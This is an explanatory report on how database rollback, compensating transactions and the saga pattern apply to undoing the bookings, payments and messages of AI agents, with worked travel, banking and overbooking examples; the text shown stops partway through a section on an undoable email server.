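# Compensating transactions and the saga pattern as precedents for undoing AI agent actions

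## Why some actions can be rolled back and others only compensated

A compensating action is a new action that counteracts the result of an earlier step after that step has taken effect. For example, a refund compensates for a charge, and a cancellation compensates for a booking. The charge or booking still happened, so compensation is a less complete way of undoing an action than a database rollback. A saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action ready in case the series has to stop halfway. Engineers have used this method in business software since the 1980s. Since 2025, several makers of software for AI agents have adopted it because agents now book, pay and send messages on people's behalf and sometimes make mistakes.

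### What a database can take back

A transaction groups several changes to a database so that either all of them happen or none does. *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, gives the example of a payment of 100 dollars from Alice to Bob. The database must lower Alice's balance and her bank branch's total, then raise Bob's balance and his branch's total. Without a transaction, a crash after the second change would take 100 dollars from Alice without giving it to Bob. The programmer prevents this by putting the four commands between a BEGIN and a COMMIT. Until the COMMIT, the changes are provisional and no other user can see them. If the program detects partway through that Alice's balance has gone negative, it issues a ROLLBACK instead, and the database cancels everything since the BEGIN. Once committed, the changes are permanent, and even a crash a moment later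 does not lose them.

Rollback means discarding uncommitted changes or restoring a saved state, which leaves the system as if the work had never been done. One of the two devices that make this possible is a log. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, a paper from the computer maker Tandem, describes how a database records the old and new values of each record it changes, and can later use the log to restore the old values. He compares this to Theseus unwinding a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and following it back out. Following the string reverses his walk but not his killing of the Minotaur.

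The other device is a lock, which keeps other transactions away from a record while the first one is still using it. Suppose a second transaction could read Bob's provisional balance, approve a withdrawal based on it and commit. If the first transaction then rolled back, the database would have to undo the withdrawal as well, but a committed transaction can no longer be rolled back. Rollback can be complete because the lock has kept anyone outside the transaction from seeing or acting on the changes being undone.

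### Where rollback stops

Some actions never fit this scheme because nothing can undo them once they have happened. Gray called these "real" actions and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of devices that perform them. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. His remedy in the 1981 paper was for the database to keep a list of the real actions and carry them out only when the transaction commits. This is a form of gating, which means holding an action back until some condition is met, such as the success of the other steps or a person's approval. Gating works for a cash dispenser but less well for a purchase from another company, since the buyer often cannot find out whether the purchase will succeed without making it.

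Actions that involve another company are hard to roll back because each company controls its own records. A lock in a travel agency's database stops other programs from accessing the agency's records, but not the airline's. Gray used this case to show where the transaction concept "crumbles". A travel agent deals with airlines, car rental firms and hotels in turn. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but for the airline its part is a separate, finished transaction that the agent cannot abort afterwards.

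In principle the companies could commit together, using two-phase commit. A coordinator asks every participant whether it is ready, and each one that answers yes gives up its right to back out until the coordinator announces the result. But every participant has to keep its records locked until the slowest has answered, and travel arrangements can take days or weeks. Locks can also cause deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other holds. Gray cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would produce sixteen times as many. If the sellers offer short holds with a time limit, a buyer can collect all the holds first and then confirm them together. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for engineers of cloud software, lists this among the ways to need less undoing.

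A snapshot, or saved copy of an earlier state, has the same limited reach as a lock. If the agency restores this morning's copy of its own database, its records no longer contain the flight, but the airline still has the passenger's name and money. The agency may even have lost the booking reference it needs to cancel. Microsoft also warns that restoring an old state in a shared system can destroy other people's work. Suppose a flight has 10 free seats, and an agent and another customer each take one, leaving 8. If the agent's software then restores the saved value of 10, it erases the other customer's sale. The software should instead add one seat to the current count, giving 9. Gray recommended this method for quantities that change only by addition and subtraction, and remarked that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

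A system cannot lock a person's memory or restore it from a copy, so once a traveller has read a message, the sender can only follow it with more information.

All of these are external effects, which are changes an agent causes in a system or person that the software running the agent does not control.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Long before computers, bookkeepers had a rule for correcting errors. According to Gray, they never alter the books; they annotate the error and make a new, compensating entry. He applied the same rule to databases, where only a further transaction can change the effects of a committed one. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone corrects this by paying the missing sum.

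How fully compensation undoes a step depends on which effects one counts. *Compensating Action*, an entry in the Enterprise Integration Patterns catalogue of designs for connecting business software, uses the example of a mistaken bank transfer. Reversing the transfer restores the balance, but the account history now shows two transfers instead of none. For most purposes, the balance is what matters. A posted letter is harder to compensate for because it will arrive whatever the sender does, and the best available option may be to phone the customer and ask them to ignore it. Residue is whatever remains of a step's effects after attempted compensation, including records, letters, fees, other people's reactions and lost trust.

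Compensation can also fail outright. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the case of a bank that tries to reverse a credit after the account holder has withdrawn the money. The bank can overdraw the account or send collectors, but it sometimes writes the money off. A rollback inside a single database avoids this problem because the account holder cannot spend a credit before the database commits it.

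Gray sketched in 1981 how software might organise compensation. Each completed step returns the name and details of its compensating action, which the larger operation keeps in a log. If the operation has to stop, the system runs the compensating actions from the log. If none of them works, the last resort might be a message to a human, "Help, I can't handle this". In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem named this arrangement a saga and gave it a formal guarantee. A saga is a sequence of separately committed steps, each with a compensating action, and the compensating actions run in reverse order if the sequence is abandoned.

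Not every step in a saga needs to be reversible. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes a pivot, the step after which the saga can't be undone. The steps after the pivot must complete, so engineers make them safe to repeat until they succeed. Engineers decide where to put the pivot, and the rule of thumb in Enterprise Integration Patterns is to leave the action that is hardest to revert until last.

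### Agents, tool calls and lost replies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next towards a goal that a person has set, and acts through other software. A tool call is the agent's request to that software to read or change something, such as to look up fares or buy a ticket. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

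The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes how a model calls tools. A server lists its tools, each with a name, usually a description, and the form its inputs must take. The model picks one, and the agent's software sends the name and inputs to the server. The server returns a result or an error message that the model can read and act on. MCP itself has no session linking one call to the next. A server can issue an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, for the model to include in later calls, but the protocol treats it as ordinary text. Nothing in the standard exchange marks a flight, a hotel and a car as parts of one trip, so the developer has to build that grouping separately.

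Sometimes an agent sends a request and receives neither a result nor an error. If the connection drops after it asks for a hotel room, the hotel may have booked the room or may never have received the request. With an unknown outcome like this, asking again may book two rooms, and giving up may leave a booking that nobody cancels. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) describes the usual remedy for web requests, an idempotency key. The sender creates a unique value and attaches it to the request and every retry, so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. The server returns the earlier result if it has already finished the job, or replies that the request is outstanding if it is still working on it.

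The idempotency-key specification is an Internet Engineering Task Force working draft with an expiry date in August 2025, but it lists payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen among its implementers. A key prevents duplicates only if the receiving service honours it. An agent retrying a hotel booking also has to reuse the original key; if it writes a new request with a new key, it will book a second room. The key can stop a retry from repeating an action, but it can't undo an action already taken.

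### An invented trip

Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip for a small group. The agent books a fully refundable flight for 400 euros, then a hotel for 300 euros with a cancellation fee of 50 euros. It emails the travellers their itinerary, then tries to rent a car but finds none. The group needs a car, so the agent abandons the trip and compensates for the steps it has already completed.

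| Step | What rollback would restore, if it could reach this far | What compensation restores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight, 400 euros | 400 euros, and no trace of a booking | 400 euros; the airline has a booking and a cancellation on record |
| Hotel, 300 euros | 300 euros, and no trace of a booking | 250 euros; the hotel keeps 50 |
| Email to the travellers | No email | A second email that corrects the first |
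| Car | Nothing to restore | Nothing to restore |
| Money in total | 700 of 700 euros | 650 of 700 euros |

The 50-euro fee is the easiest remaining effect to deal with, because someone can look it up in advance and decide whether the risk is worth taking. The effects of the email can't be looked up this way. The travellers have read it, and one of them may already have turned down other plans for that week. The correction tells them that the trip is off, but it doesn't restore those plans.

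In its guide, Microsoft notes that compensation need not always follow the exact reverse of the original order. Strict reverse order would send the correction first, announcing cancellations that have not happened yet and might fail. Microsoft also questions whether a missing piece should trigger compensation at all. In its travel example, a customer has booked three flights but cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. Microsoft recommends offering another hotel and letting the customer, not the system, decide whether to cancel.

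A different order of steps would have worked better than any compensating action. If the agent had looked for the car straight after booking the flight, it would have had only the flight to cancel, with all 400 euros refunded and no email sent. But this helps only when the failure becomes apparent in time. If the agent had found a car but booked everything for the wrong week, every tool call would have reported success and no error would have triggered the compensating actions, so somebody would have had to notice the mistake.

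### Acting first and undoing later

The alternative is to catch the mistake beforehand. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask the user to confirm operations. In the invented trip, the agent would have to ask four questions, and a fare may rise while it waits for an answer. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that developers of autonomous agents "treat confirmations as friction" and rely on sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where it can do little harm. The post has no figures on how many developers think this or how much time the prompts take. A sandbox can't help much here, because the agent has to reach the airline to book a real flight.

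Letting an agent act and undoing its mistakes later is therefore appealing. How far this can replace approving each action beforehand depends partly on software and partly on the businesses and people affected. Theory can establish what a saga guarantees if its compensating actions work, but only the practice of businesses and online services can show whether a particular hotel will refund a particular room. The documentation and code of agent frameworks show who writes the compensating actions and what triggers them, and tool specifications show whether an agent could know in advance that a step cannot be undone. Experiments can measure how much a model restores after a failure, usually in simulated systems. Finding out what a refund or an apology repairs for the person who receives it requires studies with people. Real incidents involve all of these factors at once, but the ones that become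 public are mostly those that went badly, so they can show how undoing fails but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

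## What the theory of sagas guarantees

If a saga has to stop partway, the theory guarantees that a compensating action will run for every finished step, but not that things will end up as if those steps had never happened. How much the outcome differs depends mainly on what other people and programs do between a step and its compensation. Computer scientists worked out most of this between 1973 and 1992.

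### Spheres of control

In their 2011 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace trace compensation to a 1973 paper by C. T. Davies of IBM. Davies was concerned with errors that spread between programs running at the same time. Suppose one transfer puts 100 euros into account A and another moves 90 euros from A to account B. If A was nearly empty beforehand, the second transfer depends on the first, and undoing the first means undoing the second. Davies proposed drawing a boundary, which he called a sphere of control, around processes that depend on one another. The boundary would show how far an error could have spread and which processes to repair.

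Repair is harder when a process has had effects outside the database. A background job that reads employee records can restart whenever someone edits them. But once a shipping order has sent out a ship, no change to the database will turn it around. According to Colombo and Pace, the best the company can do is set up another transaction that ships some of the goods back.

Davies and his colleague L. A. Bjork also wanted to correct everything that had followed from an error. Gray describes their design as a general ledger in which each item keeps its past values, together with the chain of transactions that relied on them. When someone discovered a mistake, a compensating transaction would run and the system would pass the corrected value to every transaction that had used the wrong one. The bookkeeping put off most people who looked at the design, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle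 showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. Sagas are much more limited, because they compensate for their own steps and leave alone whatever others did in the meantime.

Gray's 1981 paper described three kinds of action. "Real" actions have to wait for the commit. Software can and must undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, but it can ignore "unprotected" ones, such as writing to a scratch file. A travel agent's bookings fit none of these, so Gray added a fourth kind, the nested transaction, which software undoes by running a compensating transaction. He accepted that outsiders would see bookings that later disappeared, and noted that some people would not call this a transaction at all.

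### The guarantee of 1987

Garcia-Molina and Salem wrote *SAGAS* (1987) to make databases faster. A long-running transaction holds database resources and delays the shorter transactions waiting for them. DevPath's course page for programmers, *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, gives the example of an insurance claim that needs human input at several stages. *SAGAS* proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones so that other transactions could run in between.

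Call the steps T1 to Tn, and call the compensating action for each step C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, where j is smaller than n

If the fourth step of a five-step saga fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. C4 does not run, because T4 is an ordinary database transaction and the database has already rolled it back.

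A compensating action undoes a step that has finished. Colombo and Pace note that it isn't meant to repair one that failed partway through, and this limit matters a good deal outside databases. Suppose a shop's software creates an order and then crashes before recording the payment. The step has not finished, so no compensating action is ready for it, but the order exists. An unknown outcome causes similar trouble. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, warns that a charge can time out and then go through after its refund.

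Compensating actions usually run in reverse order because later steps build on earlier ones. In Colombo and Pace's main example, a bookshop takes books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, the staff must unpack the books before the shop can count them as stock again. The shop can refund the customer during the unpacking because neither step depends on the other. Some formal models run compensations in strict reverse order, some run them all in parallel, and some let the programmer choose the order. Colombo and Pace found no general preference among them.

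A saga gives up isolation. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other transactions can read its result and act on it before the saga has succeeded or failed. Suppose a saga moves 100 euros between accounts at two banks. A program that adds up both accounts after the withdrawal and before the deposit will get a total that is 100 euros too low. If the deposit then fails, the compensating action returns the money to the first account, but it does not correct the total the program has already reported.

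Running the compensating actions is called backward recovery. A saga can also recover forward, by continuing with its remaining steps, if it has a save-point, a durable record of its progress. Gray had suggested save-points for long transactions because the systems of his day tended to abort all running transactions when they restarted. That was tolerable with 100 active transactions and people at terminals to resubmit them, but he thought it "inconceivable" with 10,000.

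If the system saves after every step, it can recover from a crash during T4 by rerunning only T4, without any compensating action. If the last save-point came after T2, the system can combine the two methods by running C3 to get back to the save-point and then rerunning T3 and T4. Retrying works well when the failure was caused by a crash or a busy server, but it doesn't help if T4 was a car rental and there are no cars.

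The guarantee of compensation also ends when the saga succeeds. In the life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensating action as each step completes, runs the stored actions if a later step fails, and discards them if the whole saga succeeds. An agent that books every part of a trip for the wrong week completes its saga, and the software discards the compensating actions before anyone has noticed the mistake. Some models in the survey keep compensating actions for later use. An engineer who wants to undo an agent's mistakes as well as its interrupted work would need one of those models.

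### A test for successful compensation

Even when every compensating action runs without error, someone still has to judge whether the outcome is right. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) proposes a way to check. Its theory covers transactions that were "committed erroneously", where the system detected no error and someone discovered the problem later. It therefore applies to the wrong-week booking as well as to a saga that stops halfway.

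The test compares what happened with what would have happened without the mistaken transaction. Let S be the database's initial state. Let X be the actual history, consisting of the mistaken transaction, the later transactions that read its results, and the compensation. Let Y be a history consisting of only the later transactions. The compensation is sound if X(S) = Y(S), meaning that both histories, starting from S, leave the database in the same final state.

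Korth and his co-authors prove that compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each operation of the later transactions. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. For example, if an account holding 50 euros receives a mistaken 100 and then a genuine deposit of 20, it holds 170. Removing the 100 leaves 70, the same balance as if the mistake had never happened. They prove this by moving the compensation back past each later operation until it directly follows the mistake and the two cancel out.

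Gray had recommended the same method for additions and subtractions, and the 1990 theorem extends it to any operations that commute. The method can fail when a later transaction makes a decision based on what it reads.

Suppose again that an account holds 50 euros and the bank adds 100 by mistake. The account holder then tries to withdraw some money, which the bank allows only if the balance covers it. The bank later discovers its mistake and takes the 100 back.

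| Attempted withdrawal | Balance after the attempt | Balance after the bank removes the 100 | Balance if the 100 had never arrived | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 110 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 120 | 30 | −70 | 50, withdrawal refused | No |
| 200 | 150, withdrawal refused | 50 | 50, withdrawal refused | Yes |

Compensation works for any withdrawal of up to 50, which the bank would have allowed without the mistake, and for any attempt above 150, which it refuses either way. It fails for amounts in between, which the bank allows only because of the mistake. A withdrawal that checks the balance does not commute with the removal of the 100. If the removal comes first, the balance is 50 and the bank refuses a withdrawal of 120, but if the withdrawal comes first, the bank pays it.

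The bank's arithmetic is correct in all three rows. An engineer can't tell from the compensating action "subtract 100" alone whether it is safe, because that depends on what the account holder did while the money was there. This is a problem for any advance promise that a particular step can be undone.

### Unsound but acceptable

Soundness is a strict standard, and businesses often accept less. Korth and his co-authors give the example of a flight with 100 seats, where 95 are reserved and the airline has turned away 10 requests. A customer reserves the last 5 seats, so the airline turns away a group of 3. The first customer then cancels. The flight is back to 95 reservations, but the count of rejected requests is now 11.

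Without the first customer, the group would have had their seats, and there would have been 98 reservations and still only 10 rejections. The compensation is therefore unsound, though the paper calls the result "intuitively acceptable", and airlines do treat cancellations this way. The group of 3 might not find it acceptable, because the database records them only as one more rejection and the cancellation does nothing for them. The airline could do better with a waiting list. As an example of compensation that goes beyond undoing, the paper mentions a cancellation that moves waiting passengers into the freed seats.

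For cases like this, the paper defines weaker kinds of soundness. The designer chooses a condition that must hold after the compensation if it would have held without the mistake. For the airline, the condition might be that reservations never exceed seats. The cancelled booking passes, since 95 and 98 are both below 100. For the bank, the condition might be that no balance is negative. The withdrawal of 120 fails even this weaker test, because the account would have held 50 euros without the mistake and is now at minus 70.

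The weaker test can therefore separate a tolerable result from a bad one, but only according to a condition that someone has chosen. In the paper's example, a customer returns a purchase. The sale may have prompted the shop to order more stock from its supplier and to add the customer to a mailing list. Before the test can be applied, the shop has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to give the customer cash or store credit, whether to cancel its own order, and whether to keep the customer on the mailing list.

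Even some of the weaker theorems require that later transactions never branch on what they read, and the paper concedes that many transactions in practical systems do not meet this condition. It recommends releasing early results only to transactions that do and making the others wait. The bank, for example, could accept further deposits at once but let nobody spend the new 100 euros until it has checked them. This gating would apply only to people whose spending could make the mistake expensive.

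Korth and his co-authors also leave out Gray's "real" actions for simplicity. Their test compares two database states. It can show whether a balance or a seat count is correct, but the memory of someone who read a mistaken email isn't part of either state.

### Compensable, pivot and retriable steps

The terms engineers now use for steps that can't be undone come from research on multidatabase systems, which are layers of software that run transactions across several existing databases. The databases' owners are often unwilling to change them or give up control, so the software has to work within what each database allows. An agent working through other companies' booking systems faces much the same limits.

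In 1990 Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues described a model in which a single transaction could mix steps that have a compensating action with steps that don't. The model also took advantage of the fact that more than one system can often do the same job. If one airline's database refuses a booking, the transaction can try another airline. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, built recovery on compensable steps, which a compensating action can counteract, and retriable steps, which will eventually succeed if the system repeats them often enough, whatever has happened in the meantime.

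Paying money into an account is normally retriable, since the worst that can happen is that the bank's system is down for a while. Taking money out is not, because the account may be empty by the next attempt.

By 1992 researchers were placing a pivot between the compensable steps and the retriable ones. In rough outline, the compensable steps commit first. The systems responsible for the retriable steps save a durable record of what they will have to do. Once all of those systems have reported back, the coordinating software attempts the pivot. If the pivot fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps that have committed, and the retriable steps never take effect. If the pivot succeeds, the software commits the retriable steps, repeating any that fail until they go through.

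In the invented trip, the email therefore goes last, because the agent can't take it back but can keep resending it until it gets through. The car has to come earlier, because it may be unavailable and retrying won't fix that. The flight is fully refundable and can go first. If the hotel were non-refundable, it would be the pivot, and the agent should book it only after the flight and the car. The agent could then abandon the trip at no cost until it paid for the hotel.

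The scheme allows only one step that the agent can neither undo nor be sure of completing. Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable and either could sell out. Whichever the agent books first, it may then be unable to book the other. The agent could ask for a short hold on one of them, if the seller offers that. It could also accept any decent hotel in town instead of one particular hotel, which makes that step nearly retriable, as trying a second airline does for the flight. If neither is possible, someone has to accept the risk of being left with only one booking, and it's better to ask the traveller about that before the first payment.

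Retrying also requires that no other step has used details from the failed attempt, because the second attempt may return different ones. For example, if the agent has already emailed the travellers a pick-up time of noon and the repeated car booking is for three o'clock, the saga completes but the travellers turn up at the wrong time.

### When a compensating action fails

All of this assumes that compensating actions work, and the theory mainly deals with that by requiring them to. Korth and his co-authors write that once a system decides to compensate, the compensating transaction must complete, since it makes no sense to abort it. They trace the idea that a compensating transaction cannot abort itself to Garcia-Molina's work, including the saga paper. If the computer crashes partway through, the system should resume the compensation afterwards instead of undoing it.

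When a system resumes after a crash, it may be unclear whether its last action took effect. Gray therefore required undo operations to be restartable, meaning that a repeated undo changes nothing. He gave each record a version number, and the undo operation does nothing if the record already has the correct version. For a refund sent to another company, an idempotency key similarly prevents a repeated request from issuing a second refund.

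These precautions cover crashes but not bugs in a compensating action. If the system runs a buggy action again, it will probably hit the same error, and the saga can then neither finish nor go back. "Sagas" suggests two remedies. One is a recovery block, a second piece of code written in advance that takes over when the first fails. For a hotel booking, the first might cancel through the hotel's website and the second might email the front desk. The other remedy is to hand the problem to a person. Colombo and Pace's bookshop also notifies a human operator when a compensation fails, much as Gray had proposed. So even in theory a saga needs someone on call, who steps in after payments have already gone through.

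The chance that all of a saga's compensating actions work depends on how many there are. If each works with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them work with probability p to the power k. Assuming p is 98%, ten compensating actions all work about 82% of the time.

| Reliability of each action | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
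| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

These chances of a clean result apply only when the software has to undo that many steps, and most sagas never have to. Suppose each of the ten forward steps also succeeds 98% of the time, and the saga compensates as soon as one fails. Then about 82% of all sagas complete, nearly 17% stop with nothing left to undo, and 1.5% end up partly undone. Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on what the steps are. It might be fine for restaurant reservations, where a failed cancellation leaves a table empty, but with international payments, money would regularly go missing.

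It is optimistic to assume that the compensating actions fail independently. If a saga stops because the payment service is down, every refund that goes through that service will fail too. Retrying helps with this kind of failure. If each action gets a second attempt with an independent 98% chance of success, all ten succeed 99.6% of the time, although the second attempt may have to wait until the service is back. But retrying won't help if the hotel doesn't give refunds.

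## How businesses and software services have used compensation

Businesses cancelled orders and refunded customers long before anyone proved theorems about compensation, and they accept more leftover effects than the theory allows. Since the early 2000s, software makers have built compensation into standards and products for connecting business systems. Most of what they have published is engineering advice, and there are few measurements of how well compensation works.

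### From web-service standards to Temporal

A workflow engine is a program that takes a business process, such as handling an insurance claim, through its steps over days or weeks. It can't keep database records locked for that long, so it needs a way to undo steps that have already committed.

In the early 2000s, BEA Systems, IBM and Microsoft wrote the WS-Transaction specification for systems that work together over the web. One part covered short all-or-nothing operations, and the other, which became WS-BusinessActivity, covered long-running work. In the long-running case, each participant notifies a coordinator when it has completed its step. If the whole activity succeeds, the coordinator sends a "close" message, and the participant no longer needs to be able to undo its step. Otherwise the coordinator sends "compensate", and the participant reports that it has compensated or that it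 has failed. A travel agency could use this protocol to request a cancellation from a hotel, but the hotel still decided what the cancellation involved and what it cost.

WS-BPEL, a language for describing business processes, became a standard in 2007. A programmer can group activities and attach a compensation handler to the group. If the larger process fails later, the engine by default runs the handlers of the completed groups in reverse order, as in a saga. BPMN 2.0, a notation for drawing business processes, lets designers show compensation in the diagram. Camunda (2012), a maker of workflow software, illustrates this with someone who makes coffee, finds there is no milk and throws the coffee away, which ends the process tidily but doesn't recover the coffee.

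Some general-purpose server software also supports compensation. JBoss, a family of products for running Java applications, offers compensation-based transactions that keep the two phases of two-phase commit but change the first. In that phase, each participant commits its changes immediately and logs a handler that can undo them later, instead of holding the changes back until every participant is ready.

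Many companies have since split their applications into microservices, small programs that engineers can change separately and that often have their own databases. An online shop might have separate services for stock, orders and payments. A single purchase then updates several databases within one company, much as Gray's travel agent had to deal with several companies.

Temporal, a newer system, records a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. Developers write a saga in an ordinary programming language and add the compensating actions themselves. Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* explains that the product can't supply them because a failed money transfer may call for returning the funds, while a shipping problem may only require releasing the reserved stock.

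### What practitioners report

The best evidence on what engineers do in practice comes from Laigner, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Data Management in Microservices*. They reviewed 10 articles about companies' use of microservices, examined the code of 9 popular open-source applications and surveyed more than 120 practitioners online, not all of whom answered every question.

The researchers asked participants how they coordinated work that spanned several services. Of the 162 answers, 38 were sagas, 24 with a central coordinator and 14 without, and only 11 were two-phase commit. Another 37 were "orchestration", meaning that one program directs the others. This overlaps with centrally coordinated sagas, so the true share of sagas is uncertain. Two-phase commit was clearly unpopular, and the researchers found no sign of it in the articles or the open-source code.

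Of the participants who directed work centrally, 51.2% used a custom-made engine. Most participants who described how they kept data consistent across services said they had written workflows and checks into their own applications. The quality of compensation in these systems therefore depends heavily on each team's code.

The open-source applications show how that code can go wrong. In at least seven of the nine, one service checks something with another and then proceeds as if the answer will stay true. For example, a shopping cart confirms that an item is in stock and sends the order on, but another customer may buy the last one before the order service processes the order. An insurance application saves a customer's quote and then tries to notify another service. If the notification fails, the application logs the error and continues without undoing the quote or trying again.

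Fixing inconsistent data accounted for 19% of the answers about participants' most pressing difficulties. Some participants repaired databases by hand, and one described the method as a "guessing and fixing error approach". The survey figures show which mechanisms engineers choose and what troubles them, but not how often compensating actions run or succeed, so they don't establish whether a typical saga is closer to 98% or 99.9% reliable.

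### What engineers are told to do when compensation fails

Both Microsoft and Temporal tell engineers to expect some compensating actions to fail. Microsoft recommends first trying to finish the original work by retrying the failed step or substituting an equivalent service. If that doesn't work, the software reads its stored record of completed steps and sends out the compensating actions. When one of these keeps failing, the message requesting it moves to a dead-letter queue, a holding area for messages the system couldn't process, and staff receive an alert describing what went wrong. In ambiguous or high-impact cases, the workflow can pause for a person to decide whether to compensate.

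Microsoft's design can also start compensation when a customer asks to cancel an operation that has already succeeded. It could therefore cancel a trip an agent had booked for the wrong week, if the sellers still allowed cancellation.

Temporal's *Saga Pattern* guide covers steps that fail partway through. In the original theory, a compensating action becomes available only when its step has finished. Temporal advises developers to register the action before the step starts, because a service might charge a card and then crash before reporting success. The action must then run safely even when there is nothing to undo.

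In the guide's example, software opens a customer account in four steps: it creates the account, adds an address, adds a client record and links a bank account. If the last step fails, the software disconnects any bank account it may have linked, removes the client record and clears the address. It leaves the customer account in place because the developers have decided that an empty one does no harm.

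Registering early still leaves a problem with delayed requests. Suppose a hotel booking request is delayed in the network. The compensating action looks for a booking, finds none and finishes successfully. Then the request arrives and the hotel books the room. To prevent this, the hotel's system would have to record that the request's idempotency key was cancelled and reject the request when it arrives.

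If a compensating action fails, Temporal recommends retrying it without an overall time limit. If it fails permanently, the software should log the failure, continue with the other compensating actions and alert a person. But in the Python and TypeScript samples in Temporal's guide, a permanent failure ends the loop, so the remaining compensating actions never run. The Go sample continues but discards the error without logging it.

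Continuing after a failure isn't always right, either. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, if the unpacking fails and the software continues anyway, the shop will offer customers books that are still in a parcel. The software should go ahead with the refund but wait before updating the stock.

### Keeping others from acting on half-finished work

Because sagas give up isolation, one saga may overwrite another's update or read a change that the other later reverses. If someone changes a price while a saga is running, the saga may read 80 euros at the start and 95 euros when it takes payment. Microsoft lists six safeguards, which an online shop might use as follows.

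| Safeguard | Example in an online shop |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic lock | Mark an order as pending so that other programs know not to ship it |
| Commutative updates | Subtract one item from the current stock instead of writing a new total |
| Pessimistic view | Award loyalty points after payment succeeds, so that nobody spends points the shop may take back |
| Reread values | Check the price again just before charging, and start again if it has changed |
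| Version file | Log each operation on an order, so that a cancellation that arrives early still takes effect in the right order |
| Concurrency based on risk | Use a saga for a 20-euro purchase and a distributed transaction for a 20,000-euro one |

Microsoft recommends these measures but gives no figures for how many errors they prevent. A "pending" label protects an order only from programs that check for it. Rereading the stock level would help the shopping carts that Laigner and colleagues examined, but another customer could still buy the item between the second check and the sale. To prevent that, the stock service would have to check and reserve the item in one step.

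### Write-offs, retries and apologies

Businesses sometimes prefer a less reliable method because preventing every error can cost more than correcting some. Hohpe (2004) made this case in *Starbucks Does Not Use Two-Phase Commit* after watching a coffee shop in Tokyo. The cashier took the money, marked a cup, queued it for the baristas, and served the next customer without waiting for the drink.

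If a customer can't pay after the barista has made the drink, the shop throws the drink away, which is a write-off. If the drink is wrong, the barista makes another, which is a retry. If the machine breaks down, the cashier refunds the customer, which is a compensating action.

With two-phase commit, the customer would stand at the till holding the money until the drink was ready, then trade one for the other. The shop would never waste a drink or owe a refund, but it would serve far fewer people. House buyers often choose this safer kind of exchange. They pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the documents are ready, because a failed purchase would cost them much more than a wasted drink costs a coffee shop.

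Hohpe also mentions internet providers that sometimes failed to bill active customers. The lost revenue was small, so the providers let the errors happen and ran occasional reports to find the unbilled accounts. This was cheap because the providers bore the loss and customers rarely complained about free service. If the providers had billed customers twice, the customers would have borne the loss, and waiting for an occasional report would have been harder to defend.

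Pat Helland and David Campbell of Microsoft took this reasoning further in "Building on Quicksand", which they presented in 2009 at CIDR, a database research conference. The programme lists the paper in a panel of perspectives, and it makes an argument about system design without experimental evidence. The abstract, which Helland posted on his blog in *"Building on Quicksand" Paper for CIDR*, starts with a computer that has a backup in case it fails. If the backup is far away, the main computer may confirm a customer's request before the backup receives it, because waiting would be too slow. If the main computer then fails, the backup takes over with no record of the confirmed request.

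An airline's main computer could therefore sell the last seat on a flight and then crash, and the backup could sell it again. Grinev (2010), in *Be ready to apologize to your customers*, was at first troubled that such systems could overbook planes or clear bounced cheques. In his summary, Helland and Campbell answer that businesses already make such decisions on imperfect information, and that every business should be ready to apologise.

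Airlines oversell flights on purpose because some passengers don't turn up. Suppose a flight has 100 seats at 200 euros each, every ticket holder independently has a 95% chance of turning up, and no-shows get no refund. Each passenger left without a seat costs the airline 600 euros in payments and rebooking.

| Tickets sold | Average number left without a seat | Extra sales (euros) | Average cost of apologies (euros) | Average gain (euros) |
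| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 104 | 0.37 | 800 | 222 | 578 |
| 106 | 1.29 | 1,200 | 776 | 424 |
| 108 | 2.77 | 1,600 | 1,661 | −61 |

With these invented figures, the airline does best by selling 104 tickets, even though it will have to turn someone away on about 23% of flights. It can plan for this because it flies often enough to know how many people usually miss their flights and how much it usually costs to turn someone away. But the 600 euros covers only the airline's cost, not what a passenger loses by missing a wedding, for example. The airline has no reason to count that loss unless it leads to a claim or a lost customer.

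### An email store that could be rewound

One research project tried to combine rollback with compensation and measured the result. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a system that let the administrator of an email server undo mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Restoring a backup would also have removed all the mail that had arrived since the mistake. Their system worked in three stages:

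- **Rewind:** The administrator restores the whole server to a saved state from before the mistake.
- **Repair:** The administrator fixes the problem, for example by correcting the filter or replacing the faulty software.
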